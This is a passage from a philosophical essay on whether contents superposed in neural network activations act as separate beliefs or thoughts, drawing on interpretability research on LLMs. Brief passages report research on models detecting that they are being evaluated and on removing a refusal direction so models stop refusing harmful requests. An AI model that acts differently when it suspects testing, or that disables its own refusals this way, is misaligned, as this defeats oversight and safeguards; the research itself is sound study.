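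Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose more general requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. To count as belief-like, a representation should be accurate about matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true. It should be uniform, so that the same kind of representation works across different subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output. Their earlier *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, and that systems with goals other than truth will often need to track the truth to achieve them.

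The propositions that Feng and colleagues extracted meet some of these standards. They were accurate on simple passages. Swapping the tags shows that the model uses the bindings. The results when the model was told to answer the opposite also fit this, because a model needs some way to avoid the right answer if it has to give a wrong one reliably. The results for stories and Spanish are modest evidence of uniformity, but all the propositions were about countries, jobs and food. Coherence is untested, because the probes can't express negation.

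Even a representation that did well on all four standards might concern only what a passage says. A reader of a novel knows where the hero lives without believing that he exists. Feng and colleagues invented the people in their passages, so the model had no other information about them that could conflict with the text. A passage that contradicts something the model learned in training, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, would be more revealing. If the probes found the proposition that the tower is in Rome, but the model still gave directions to Paris when a user asked how to visit it, the content would be present without being a belief about the world.

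The same problem affects attempts to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers take activations from three depths and present the two options in both orders, to cancel any tendency to favour the one mentioned last. These are sensible controls for the wording, but asking about belief doesn't guarantee that the oracle detects one. It might give the same answer if the activations merely represented the topic of evaluations.

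Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no direct way to check such beliefs either, so they varied the evidence available to the model. Their descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic. A belief about being in a test should respond to evidence in this way, but so should a mere suspicion. Telling them apart would require seeing how the model acts on the content.

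A network could in principle mark attitudes as well as contents. In Smolensky's scheme, a filler can itself be a structure, so a chess program could bind "I win this game" to a role for goals and "moving the queen wins" to a role for judgments. A readout could then recover the attitude along with the proposition. But if an attitude consists in how the rest of the network uses a content, as it does in the thermostat, two networks could have the same activation vector and different attitudes, and no readout of the vector alone could distinguish them. For example, one network might use the vector to decide what to do, while the other uses it only to answer questions about a story.

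## Whether superposed contents have separate effects

If an attitude depends partly on how a network uses a content, it matters whether the network can use one content in a vector without using the others. Everyday explanation assumes that minds can do this, as when Clouseau reasons from his belief about the train and not from his belief about the hotel. An argument from the early 1990s implies that superposed contents have no effects at all, so a network can't use any of them in this way.

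### Causes that never occur

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), Fodor and McLaughlin directed the argument at Smolensky's tensor products, which represent a structure by multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results. Nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack", so tokening a written sentence (producing an instance of it) also tokens its constituents. But a network can have the pattern for Jack loving Jill on its units without the pattern for Jack occurring anywhere. In a passage quoted in Aydede's *Language of Thought*, they conclude that it would be "a miracle" if the effects of such a vector depended on its constituents.

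The same is true of the rain example. When it is raining and dark, the units have the pattern (1.4, 0.2), not the pattern for rain alone, (0.6, 0.8), or the pattern for darkness alone, (0.8, −0.6). By Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, neither of those separate patterns has occurred, so neither can cause anything.

Smolensky compared superposed vectors to a musical chord, in which the notes' sound waves add up to one complicated wave but a listener can still pick out each note. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, rejects the comparison. Sound waves pass through one another unchanged, so each note's wave is present in the chord, whereas a tensor product vector can occur even if its constituents never have. He adds that if the constituents were present as the waves are, the network would just be a classical symbol system running on unusual hardware.

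Smolensky also argued that constituents are indispensable for explaining what a network does. Tetzlaff illustrates this with a network that receives a vector $v$ for the pair (x, y) and has to produce the vector for (y, x). Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be matrices of weights that extract the first and second items, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be matrices that put an item in first or second place. The output is then

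$$C_1E_2v + C_2E_1v = (C_1E_2 + C_2E_1)\,v = Wv$$

The network needs only the matrix $W$, which it applies in one step. The vectors for x and y help explain why $W$ works, but they never appear on any units. Tetzlaff concludes that this explanation is mathematical, not causal. In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, Fodor (1997) had similarly dismissed the idea that structure could explain thought "acausally" as too good to be true.

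Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, accepts part of this description. He says that the computation manipulates the activations of single units, which have no meaning of their own, rather than the meaningful elements. He doesn't regard this as an objection, because the computation still produces the right symbolic results.

An experiment by David Chalmers shows that a network can operate directly on superposed contents. Aydede describes the set-up, and Chalmers defends the general point in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). One network compressed 125 active sentences, built from five names and five verbs, and their passive versions into vectors. A second network learned from 70 examples to turn active vectors into passive ones, and then converted all of the remaining 55 correctly. It never unpacked a sentence into words. This counts against *Connectionist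 Languages of Thought* (Lormand 1991), which argues that a network has to turn such vectors back into separate symbols before it can reason with them in a general way. However, changing a sentence to the passive is a very simple kind of reasoning.

Aydede points out that Fodor and McLaughlin's claim is empirical and that they never argue for it. Still, Chalmers's result doesn't show that the constituents were causes. Tetzlaff allows that a network can be "functionally sensitive" to structure, meaning that its outputs vary with the structure in the right way, even though the constituents don't cause those outputs.

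### Properties as causes

Fodor and McLaughlin assume that a cause has to be an item that occurs separately, but a drinks machine that Lormand adapts from Martin Davies seems to be a counterexample. The machine takes coins that are round or square and red or blue. One mechanism delivers coffee if the coin is round, and another delivers tea if it is square. Red coins also bring milk, and blue ones don't. With a round red coin, the shape causes the coffee and the colour causes the milk. Yet the shape and the colour are properties of the same object in the same place, not parts of it in the way that words are parts of a sentence.

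Lormand agrees that a system could in principle combine representations like this, but doubts that it could combine enough of them. A single unit has only two suitable properties at a time, its activation and its threshold. For groups of units, he counts the properties of each member. Because these have different locations, he treats them as parts. He doesn't consider weighted sums over the whole group. A group of 4,096 units has 4,096 such sums that can vary independently, and many more that can vary almost independently.

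The readout for rain is a weighted sum of this kind. When it is raining and dark, the sum is 1. This sum is a property of the actual activations, and a later unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 receives it as input. If the sum had been 0, the unit would not have activated. The pattern for rain alone hasn't occurred, but the vector has the property that rain gives it, and that property affects the later unit.

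Tetzlaff discusses a similar proposal by Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who say that the cause is the fact that the vector has the constituent, not the constituent itself. He replies that this fact is a relation between the vector and a diagram of symbols that the vector translates. No unit can detect such a relation, so the network would have to represent it, and he argues that no part of the vector could do this. The reply works if having a constituent means translating a diagram. It doesn't apply to the readout, because the later unit only has to add up the signals that reach it.

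In a transformer, the components also occur separately in a sense, because each layer computes its vector before adding it to the residual stream. Hadley (1996) argues in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* that constituents can have effects in this way, by helping to determine the mathematical properties of the vector they go into. Tetzlaff replies to such arguments that a vector that came about by chance would have the same effects. He is right that a later layer responds only to the present vector, whatever its history, but this is no reason to deny that the present vector's properties are causes. Hadley also observes that a classical symbol, such as the word "Jack", has effects only in a system with processes that read it. So it would be unfair to ignore a network's connections when asking what its vectors can do.

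### Which components are causes

A vector can be written as a sum in many ways, so it would be absurd to treat every possible component as a separate cause. Similarly, a scale that shows three kilograms hasn't responded separately to one kilogram and to two.

Guarini (1996) answers in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that a classical system has the same problem. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" by itself rules out dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The system divides it at the spaces because of how it is wired, and a network's wiring can likewise favour one division of a vector.

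How far the wiring determines how the vector divides into components depends on how many later units receive the vector. If only the rain unit does, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the vector raises the unit's input by 1, but so does adding (1, 0.5), so its weights don't distinguish between these components. If the darkness unit, with weights 0.8 and −0.6, also receives the vector, the first change leaves that unit's input the same, while the second raises it by 0.5. (0.6, 0.8) is then the only change that raises the rain unit's input by 1 without changing the darkness unit's input. Together, the two units' weights identify rain and darkness as the components that have separate effects.

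When a vector has more linear readouts than dimensions, no way of dividing it into components can fully separate the components' effects. In the triangle of three features on two units, the three linear readouts always add up to zero, so no change to the vector can alter just one of them. In a real model, thousands of later units take each vector as input, and the best division may be one in which each component mainly affects its own set of units but also slightly affects the others.

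The dispute about tensor products was also about systematicity, the fact that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an architecture that guarantees this. *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity?* (1997) argues that Smolensky's explanation survives the objections classicists had recently raised but fails for other reasons, and that the classicists themselves have offered little more than a promise of an explanation. A network could fail to guarantee systematicity even if every content in its vectors had its own effects.

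### Adding, removing and swapping directions

Experimenters can test whether a content has its own effects by changing it and watching the output. If $v$ is a direction of length one and $h$ is an activation vector, the usual changes are

$$\text{steering: } h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Steering adds the direction to the vector at a chosen strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes the vector's component along that direction. Researchers can also replace this component with the one another input produces, as Feng and Steinhardt did with binding tags.

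Ablating rain from (1.4, 0.2) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is darkness alone. In the triangle, when the first and second features are active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and each has a readout of 0.5. Ablating the first direction leaves (0, 0.87) and raises the second readout to 0.75. Subtracting everything the first feature contributed, which is (1, 0), would raise it to 1. So when directions overlap, "removing a content" can mean either of these operations, and both change the other readouts.

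Trained models often respond to steering in the expected way. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the feature can affect the output, but little evidence that its effects are separate from those of other contents, because the bridge dominated the whole conversation.

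*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) provides a better example. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, it identifies a direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. Removing it mostly changed scores on general tests little, although they fell on TruthfulQA, a test that includes common misconceptions. Removing one content therefore left most of the model's abilities intact. But refusing is closer to a policy than to a thought, and a good average score doesn't show that the other contents of each vector were unchanged.

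### Two rhymes in one vector

In the closest thing to a Clouseau experiment on a language model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme in advance, or written most of the line first and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

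To find out, they replaced the model's feed-forward parts with a large set of sparse features that approximate what those parts compute, which let them trace how features contributed to one another. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had helped to activate them. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word and also influenced the words leading up to it, so the model seemed to be building a line that could end in "rabbit".

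Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the planned word and added features for "green", the model ended the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. The interventions worked only at the line break, which suggests that the activations there contained the plan. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

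As with Clouseau's two beliefs, both candidates were present, either would have been enough, and one of them shaped the result. Suppressing "rabbit" left intact the model's ability to write a sensible line and its alternative plan, "habit". So "rabbit" passes a rough version of the test of separate presence, and its effect on the line differed from the effect "habit" had once "rabbit" was suppressed.

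In some ways the poem is an easier case than Clouseau's. The two words lead to different endings, so the ending shows which one the model used, whereas Clouseau's two beliefs lead to the same conclusion. The line can also end in only one of the words, while a detective can use two pieces of evidence together. To show that "habit" had no effect on the original line, one would have to remove it and find that the line stayed the same. And "rabbit" is at most a word that the model intends to write, not a proposition that it reasons from.

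It is also unclear what counts as one content here. The researchers grouped several features as "rabbit", and their replacement features only approximate the model's own computation. The interventions on the original model make it unlikely that the plan is an artefact, but they don't show that "rabbit" is a single unit.

### Whether a model notices an added concept

In the poem, each content led to the word it stood for. Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), looked for a less direct effect. He recorded a model's activations for a word, subtracted its average activations for many other words, and used the difference as the direction for the word's concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the direction to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

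A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The model usually missed injections that were too weak, and its answers became confused when they were too strong.

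Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the tests of discreteness. He added an unrelated concept to the model's activations at the positions where it was reading a sentence. The model could often name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still repeat the sentence when asked to. The same activations therefore carried both the sentence and the added concept, and the question determined which of them the answer depended on. This meets the requirement for a separate causal role, although Lindsey had added one of the contents himself.

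In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) found the same 20 per cent success rate at noticing injected concepts in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by letting the model choose the concept from a list. The model was much better at judging how strong the injection was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

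In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. They concluded that the models can detect that something has happened to their activations but can't reliably identify what. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as apples.

The reports "I notice an injected thought" and "the thought is about bread" may have different causes. If almost any large disturbance produces the first report, its cause is the size of the disturbance, not the concept of bread, and only the second report depends on which direction the experimenter added. A success rate that requires both reports therefore makes it hard to tell how separately the content acts. A low rate might only mean that models are poor at describing their own states.

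### How contents change one another's effects

Two contents can affect each other even if their directions are at right angles, because a transformer rescales its vectors. Before most attention and feed-forward parts, the model divides the residual stream vector $h$ by a measure of its overall size. Some versions also subtract the average activation first. If we ignore that subtraction and some constants, the next part receives $h$ divided by its length.

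When it is only raining, the vector (0.6, 0.8) already has length 1, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves the readout for rain at 1. When it is also dark, the vector (1.4, 0.2) has length 1.41, so rescaling lowers the readout for rain to 0.71, even though the directions for rain and darkness are orthogonal.

With more features, the effect depends on their strengths. Fifty perpendicular features of strength 1 give a vector of length √50, or 7.07, so each readout is 0.141 after rescaling. Adding another feature of strength 1 lowers the others by only 1 per cent. Adding one of strength 10 instead makes the length √150, or 12.2, and lowers them by 42 per cent. If an experimenter later ablates that strong feature, all the others become 73 per cent stronger, so a change in the output might be due to them.

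Rescaling doesn't alter the ratio between two readouts, so a later unit that only compares the rain readout with the darkness readout would give the same result as before. But a unit that responds when the rain readout exceeds a fixed threshold might give a different result. Whether normalisation makes two contents inseparable in practice therefore depends on how the next part of the network uses them.

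Nonlinear units can make the effect of one content depend much more on another. A unit could add the readouts for rain and darkness, subtract 1.5 and apply a ReLU. It would stay at 0 for either content alone and respond only to both. This may be useful, for instance in deciding whether to switch on a car's headlights and wipers together, but the response can't be attributed to either content alone. Attention also links the effects of different contents, because a model's attention to the positions in a text has to add up to a fixed total. A content that increases attention to one position therefore leaves less for the others.

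Some of this coupling shows up as side effects of steering. In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) adjusted 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias. Within a moderate range, steering changed the model's answers without much loss of ability, but the effects often went beyond what a feature's label suggested. For example, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias as well as gender bias. Either the contents affected one another or the label was too narrow, and we can't tell which from the side effect alone.

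Adversarial examples may be a more extreme case. These are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them, such as a photograph with a few changes too small to see. Interference could explain them. Suppose an attacker can change 400 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with a target feature by 1/64, the typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the target's readout shifts by about 0.03. If the attacker chooses the signs so that all the errors push the readout in the same direction, it shifts by about 0.6.

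Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the models were to fool, and training the models to resist attacks reduced superposition. Such training also reduced superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. The toy models are good evidence that interference can cause such errors. The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker, because training a network to resist attacks might change many things besides superposition, and nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in such a network.

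If Gorton and Lewis are right, contents that look separate on ordinary inputs can be far from separate on inputs chosen to exploit their overlaps. This may be compatible with everyday explanation, because people's thoughts also influence one another in odd ways under hypnosis or extreme fatigue, and nobody concludes that their thoughts never have separate effects.

### Effects that an intervention creates

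An experiment can also make contents look more separate than they are. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how changing activations along a direction can have the predicted effect even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

A small example illustrates their point. Suppose a network's first hidden unit is 1 when it is raining and 0 when it is dry, but has no connection to the output unit. The second hidden unit is connected to the output unit, but is always 0 on ordinary inputs. The hidden vector is therefore (1, 0) on rainy days and (0, 0) on dry days, and its component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) is 0.71 on rainy days and 0 on dry days. On a dry day, an experimenter sets this component to its rainy value, which changes the vector to (0.5, 0.5) and sends 0.5 to the output unit. The experiment has created this effect, because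 rain did not affect the output before. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network was already using this direction to respond to rain.

Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also count some reasonable explanations as illusions. The disagreement is partly about how to describe distributed representations, which can be spread over units that do very different things. But the example shows that an intervention may reveal only what a network would do in a state it never enters, much as putting sugar in water reveals what the sugar would do when wet. Showing that a content is a cause in ordinary use also requires checking that it varies on ordinary inputs and that the parts of the network that respond to it vary with it. The planned rhyme is better evidence of such a cause than the injected concepts are, because the model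 had already activated "rabbit" on its own before anyone intervened.

Removing a content can also create new causes. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. Later parts of the models often compensated for some of the loss. One reason was normalisation, which could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect by strengthening the remaining signals.

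Stich raised this difficulty for Clark's test. Without the thought about the train, Clouseau's thought about the hotel might lead him to the same conclusion. To prevent this, an experimenter could remove the train thought while holding the later steps that depend on the hotel thought at their original values. If the conclusion then disappeared, the train thought would have been the one that produced it. Researchers can in principle do this in a network because they can record every activation before they change anything.

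### Measuring separateness

One can measure how separately two contents act by comparing a later unit's response when neither is present, when each is present alone, and when both are present. The interaction is the response to both, minus the responses to each alone, plus the response to neither. It is zero when each content adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

The table applies this to five possible units in the rain example. All five give 0 when it is dry and light. The fourth unit reads rain after normalisation, in a network where a third perpendicular feature is always present at strength 1.

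| What the unit responds to | Rain only | Darkness only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain, with some interference | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain, after normalisation | 0.71 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Contents can fail to be separate in different ways. In the second row, darkness leaks into the unit for rain, but rain still adds the same amount as before. In the fourth row, darkness has no effect of its own on the unit but reduces the effect of rain by 18 per cent. A single score would not distinguish these cases, so a good measure should report both the leak and the interaction.

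The last row is Clouseau's situation, where either belief is enough for the conclusion. The interaction is large, but that doesn't show that he used both beliefs. Finding out which one he used would still require tracing the steps between the beliefs and the conclusion.

For a language model, the comparison should use many different texts, and strengths that occur on ordinary inputs, because interference and the effect of normalisation both depend on what else is in the vector. The result would also depend on which later part of the model one measured. For example, two contents might act separately on the choice of the next word but jointly on something the model writes a paragraph later.

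Separateness is therefore a matter of degree, and it applies to a pair of contents with respect to a particular effect, not to a whole network. This is less than Fodor and McLaughlin asked for, since a word in a sentence is either there or not. But it may be enough for explanations like the one about Maria. Even if her other thoughts that afternoon changed when she left by a minute, she would still have left because she remembered her appointment.

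## Whether several thoughts can be present at once, in models and in brains

To reason only from his thought about the train while also thinking about the hotel, Clouseau must have two thoughts at the same time. A network can hold several contents at once, either in different vectors or added together in one vector. Ramsey, Stich and Garon seemed to rule out simultaneous thoughts when they said that a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time. That was a fair description of Network A, which takes one proposition at a time.

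### Many vectors or one

A transformer has a separate vector for every position at every layer, so even a short sentence can produce hundreds of them. One could still join them into one long list and call that a single pattern. By that standard, a whole brain also has only one pattern at a time, so counting patterns leaves open how many thoughts are present.

Suppose a model reads that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. The two clauses are at different positions, so the model can represent their contents in different vectors, and they needn't interfere. This is similar to O'Brien and Opie's idea that the brain has many networks, each representing one content, except that all the positions in a transformer share the same weights.

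The separation isn't complete, because attention carries information from the first clause into the vectors of the second. If the next word depends on both clauses, both will usually contribute to the vector that produces it. So it still matters how many contents can share a vector.

### Blends of word meanings

Gaskell (1996) studied this problem for speech in *Parallel Activation of Distributed Concepts*. Someone who has heard only "capt" could be about to hear "captain" or "captive". Experiments had shown that such a fragment makes it easier to recognise both "ship" and "prison", which suggests that the listener's brain activates both meanings. A localist model has one unit for each word, so it can activate any number of words without confusing them. A distributed model has to blend the words, usually by averaging their vectors.

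Gaskell tested blends of random vectors with 200 entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A blend is useful if it is closer to the words in it than to other words. For a blend of $k$ random words, the average squared distance per entry is

$$\tfrac14\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)\ \text{to a word in the blend}, \qquad \tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)\ \text{to any other word}$$

Taking square roots gives a distance of 0.35 from a blend of two words to each word in it, and 0.61 to an unrelated word. For a blend of 32 words, the distances are 0.49 and 0.51. With a vocabulary of thousands, some unrelated word will be closer to the 32-word blend than many of the words in it.

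Gaskell measured capacity as the number of blended words at which the nearest of 3,000 other words was as close to the blend as the blended words were on average. This capacity rose from about 4 words with 50 dimensions to about 32 with 800, while localist codes had no such limit.

The limit was about 16 words for random vectors with 200 entries, but below two for more realistic vectors of the same length, based on which words occur together in real texts. When Gaskell rounded every entry in the realistic vectors to 0 or 1, the limit rose to between two and four. Words for foods, for example, are close together, so a blend of one food word and an unrelated word may be as close to several other food words as to the one it contains. Similarity helped only when the blended words resembled one another, such as words that begin with the same sounds.

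These figures depend on reading a blend by measuring distances. A later layer could use learned directions instead. The earlier calculation for linear readouts shows that a vector with 4,096 dimensions can carry fifty random features with few errors. But Gaskell also tried measuring angles instead of distances, and the gap between localist and distributed codes remained.

Nobody knew how many words people activate at once, and Gaskell suggested testing whether people have a similar limit. Even if they do, it might not be a limit on thoughts, because a person who hears "capt", the start of "captive", doesn't usually notice thinking about prison.

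### Several tasks in one prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of different tasks. One prompt had twenty examples that gave the sum of two numbers in digits, and twenty each that gave it in English, French and Spanish. It ended with "91 + 83" and an arrow. A model that matched the proportions of the examples would give each of the four correct answers a probability of 25 per cent. Llama-3 70B gave them 52, 13, 11 and 22 per cent.

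GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also spread their probability over at least two tasks. In some tests the tasks needed different calculations, such as copying the first number or adding the two, so the models must have worked out more than one result. Models don't need special training to do this. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model on prompts that each contained only one task, and when given a prompt that mixed two tasks equally, it divided its probability about equally between them.

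They then looked for the mixture in the activations of Llama-3 8B. They extracted task vectors, which are activations that can make a model perform a task when researchers insert them into a prompt without examples. The vector for a mixed prompt was roughly between the vectors for the separate tasks, and closer to that of the task with more examples. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model assign probability to both tasks' answers, but it also made irrelevant answers more likely. Averaging therefore explains only part of the effect.

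*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, a prompt that mixes examples from different tasks would produce a mixed vector without any special mechanism for doing several tasks.

Xiong and colleagues found that once the model has written the first token, it tends to continue with a single task instead of a mixture, since a sum that begins in French has to continue in French.

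### Searching a graph with one vector

Models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. For each token they write, they have to choose one option, even if several continuations look promising. Hao and colleagues developed a method called Coconut, which skips this choice and feeds the model's final vector back as the next input. They suggested that such a vector, which they called a "continuous thought", could hold several search paths at once.

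*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can work this way. The task is to find which of two places can be reached from a starting point by following one-way links. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and the question is which of E and G can be reached from A. Each place has its own direction, at right angles to the others.

| Step | Places reached | Continuous thought | Readout for E | Readout for G |
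|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C | (A + B + C)/√3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (A + B + C + D + E)/√5 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first layer collects each link's start and end at one position. In the second layer, attention takes the dot product of the current thought with the start of every link. At step 1 the thought contains A, B and C, so attention selects the links that start from those places and adds their ends to the thought. The link from F has a dot product of 0, so it contributes almost nothing. The feed-forward part then removes weak traces of other places, and normalisation rescales the vector to length one. To answer the question, the model compares the readouts for E and G.

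Each step follows every available link at once, so the number of steps needed is at most the length of the longest of the shortest routes between places. In the best earlier result for a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a written chain of thought, the number of steps grew with the square of the number of places.

The vector lists only the places reached, though, and the information about how to get to them is in the vectors for the links. If the links were B→E and C→D instead of B→D and C→E, the thought at step 2 would be exactly the same. This is the binding problem again, but it doesn't matter here because the question is only about places.

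Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems of this kind. It solved nearly all of them. Models of the same size that wrote out their steps or answered immediately solved about 75 per cent, where guessing would solve 50 per cent. As in the construction, the trained thoughts had larger dot products with places the search could have reached than with others. But the dot products were larger still for the places reached most recently, and especially for those on the correct route.

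Surprisingly, the model learned to keep the alternatives even though its training examples had shown only correct routes. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer transformer. In this transformer, the strength with which the model follows links from its current places stays bounded during training, so it never grows large enough for the model to settle on a single link.

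### Models that follow a single path

The results are different for models that have already learned to write ordinary text. Soft Thinking gives such a model a probability-weighted average of several token vectors as its next input. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared QwQ-32B's predictions after this average with its predictions after only the most likely token or only the second most likely. The predictions after the average were nearly the same as those after the most likely token, and often completely different from those after the second.

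Wu and colleagues then blended pairs of tokens that led to different continuations, weighting one token 0.6 and the other 0.4. They followed both continuations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to earlier layers. Both grew stronger in the first two or three layers, then the heavier token's continuation took over and the other faded. Both continuations were therefore briefly present, but only one had much influence on the result.

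Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that Soft Thinking's blends usually consist almost entirely of one token. The token weights in QwQ-32B's blends had an average entropy of 0.18, equivalent to about 1.2 equally likely tokens. To rule this out as the whole explanation, they gave another model, Pythia-1B, equal blends of random tokens, and its predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers. This narrowing didn't occur in the same model with random weights, and it grew gradually during training, so it seems to come from learning to predict the next token.

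They also fine-tuned four language models with Coconut. Removing all the continuous thoughts lowered these models' accuracy on a graph task by at most 1 percentage point. The answer was already prominent at the first step, so the models had apparently found it while reading the question. In small models trained from scratch, the thoughts were essential, and removing them from a two-layer model reduced its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. The thoughts in these small models gave most weight to the correct next place but also some to its alternatives.

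Accuracy depended more on the width of the vectors than on the number of layers. Of two models with about 15 million weights each, the one with two layers and 768 dimensions reached 96 per cent accuracy, while the one with twelve layers and 320 dimensions reached only 72 per cent. This is to be expected if the alternatives have to share a vector, as the words in Gaskell's blends do.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) likewise found that models trained with Coconut or a similar method, CODI, rarely needed their continuous thoughts for logic problems. When they trained models on the same data to answer with or without continuous thoughts, the thoughts gave almost no advantage on those problems. Better training may therefore explain the earlier success of these methods.

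Even a pattern that looks like a search can be misleading. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model with the same sequence of lessons as Coconut but gave it fixed thinking tokens instead of feeding its vectors back in. The control showed the same apparent search, with several candidates at first and increasing weight on the right one. Removing Coconut's thoughts lowered its accuracy only from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent on graph problems. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, but there the thoughts rarely contained more than one intermediate result. So in these models the signs of several alternatives appeared mainly on the graph problems, where the thoughts weren't needed.

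Newer methods train for superposition directly. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that its models combine several chains of reasoning rather than just compressing one, and that on six mathematics tests they do better than models trained to write out their steps. *MUX* (2026) trains each vector to represent a weighted sum of the tokens in one stretch of written reasoning, and its models outperform strong alternatives on two search tests. But training on more than one line of reasoning isn't enough by itself. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on additional correct solutions to the same problem.

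The negative results are strong evidence that ordinary language models don't pursue several continuations of a blended token, but much weaker evidence that they have only one content at a time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a spread of probability over possible continuations, so a vector with fifty active features wouldn't count as superposition if they all supported the same next word. A model can also assign high probability to one next word while it represents two possible endings for the line, as the rhyme-planning model did.

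### Several thoughts or one uncertain thought

Suppose Clouseau thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the butler is guilty and a 40 per cent chance that the cook is. He may have just one uncertain thought about who did it, and it would be odd to say that he must have two because there are two suspects. Likewise, a vector that gives weight to several alternatives may not amount to several thoughts.

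Xiong and colleagues describe their results with a formula that fits this second reading:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})\;P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the probability of a particular task given the prompt. A single estimate of what the user wants could supply all these probabilities. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) similarly compares a small transformer with a predictor that uses a task vector to estimate each task's probability.

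In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) say a good continuous thought must represent the model's uncertainty. If a model would answer "yes" on some attempts and "no" on others, the thought's vector should represent both answers and how likely each is. They call this a single thought representation. The three methods they tested that need no extra training failed all four requirements in their definition, including this one.

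It is possible to put a number on how many alternatives a vector supports. If $p_i$ is the weight of each alternative, the measure in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) is the exponential of the entropy:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

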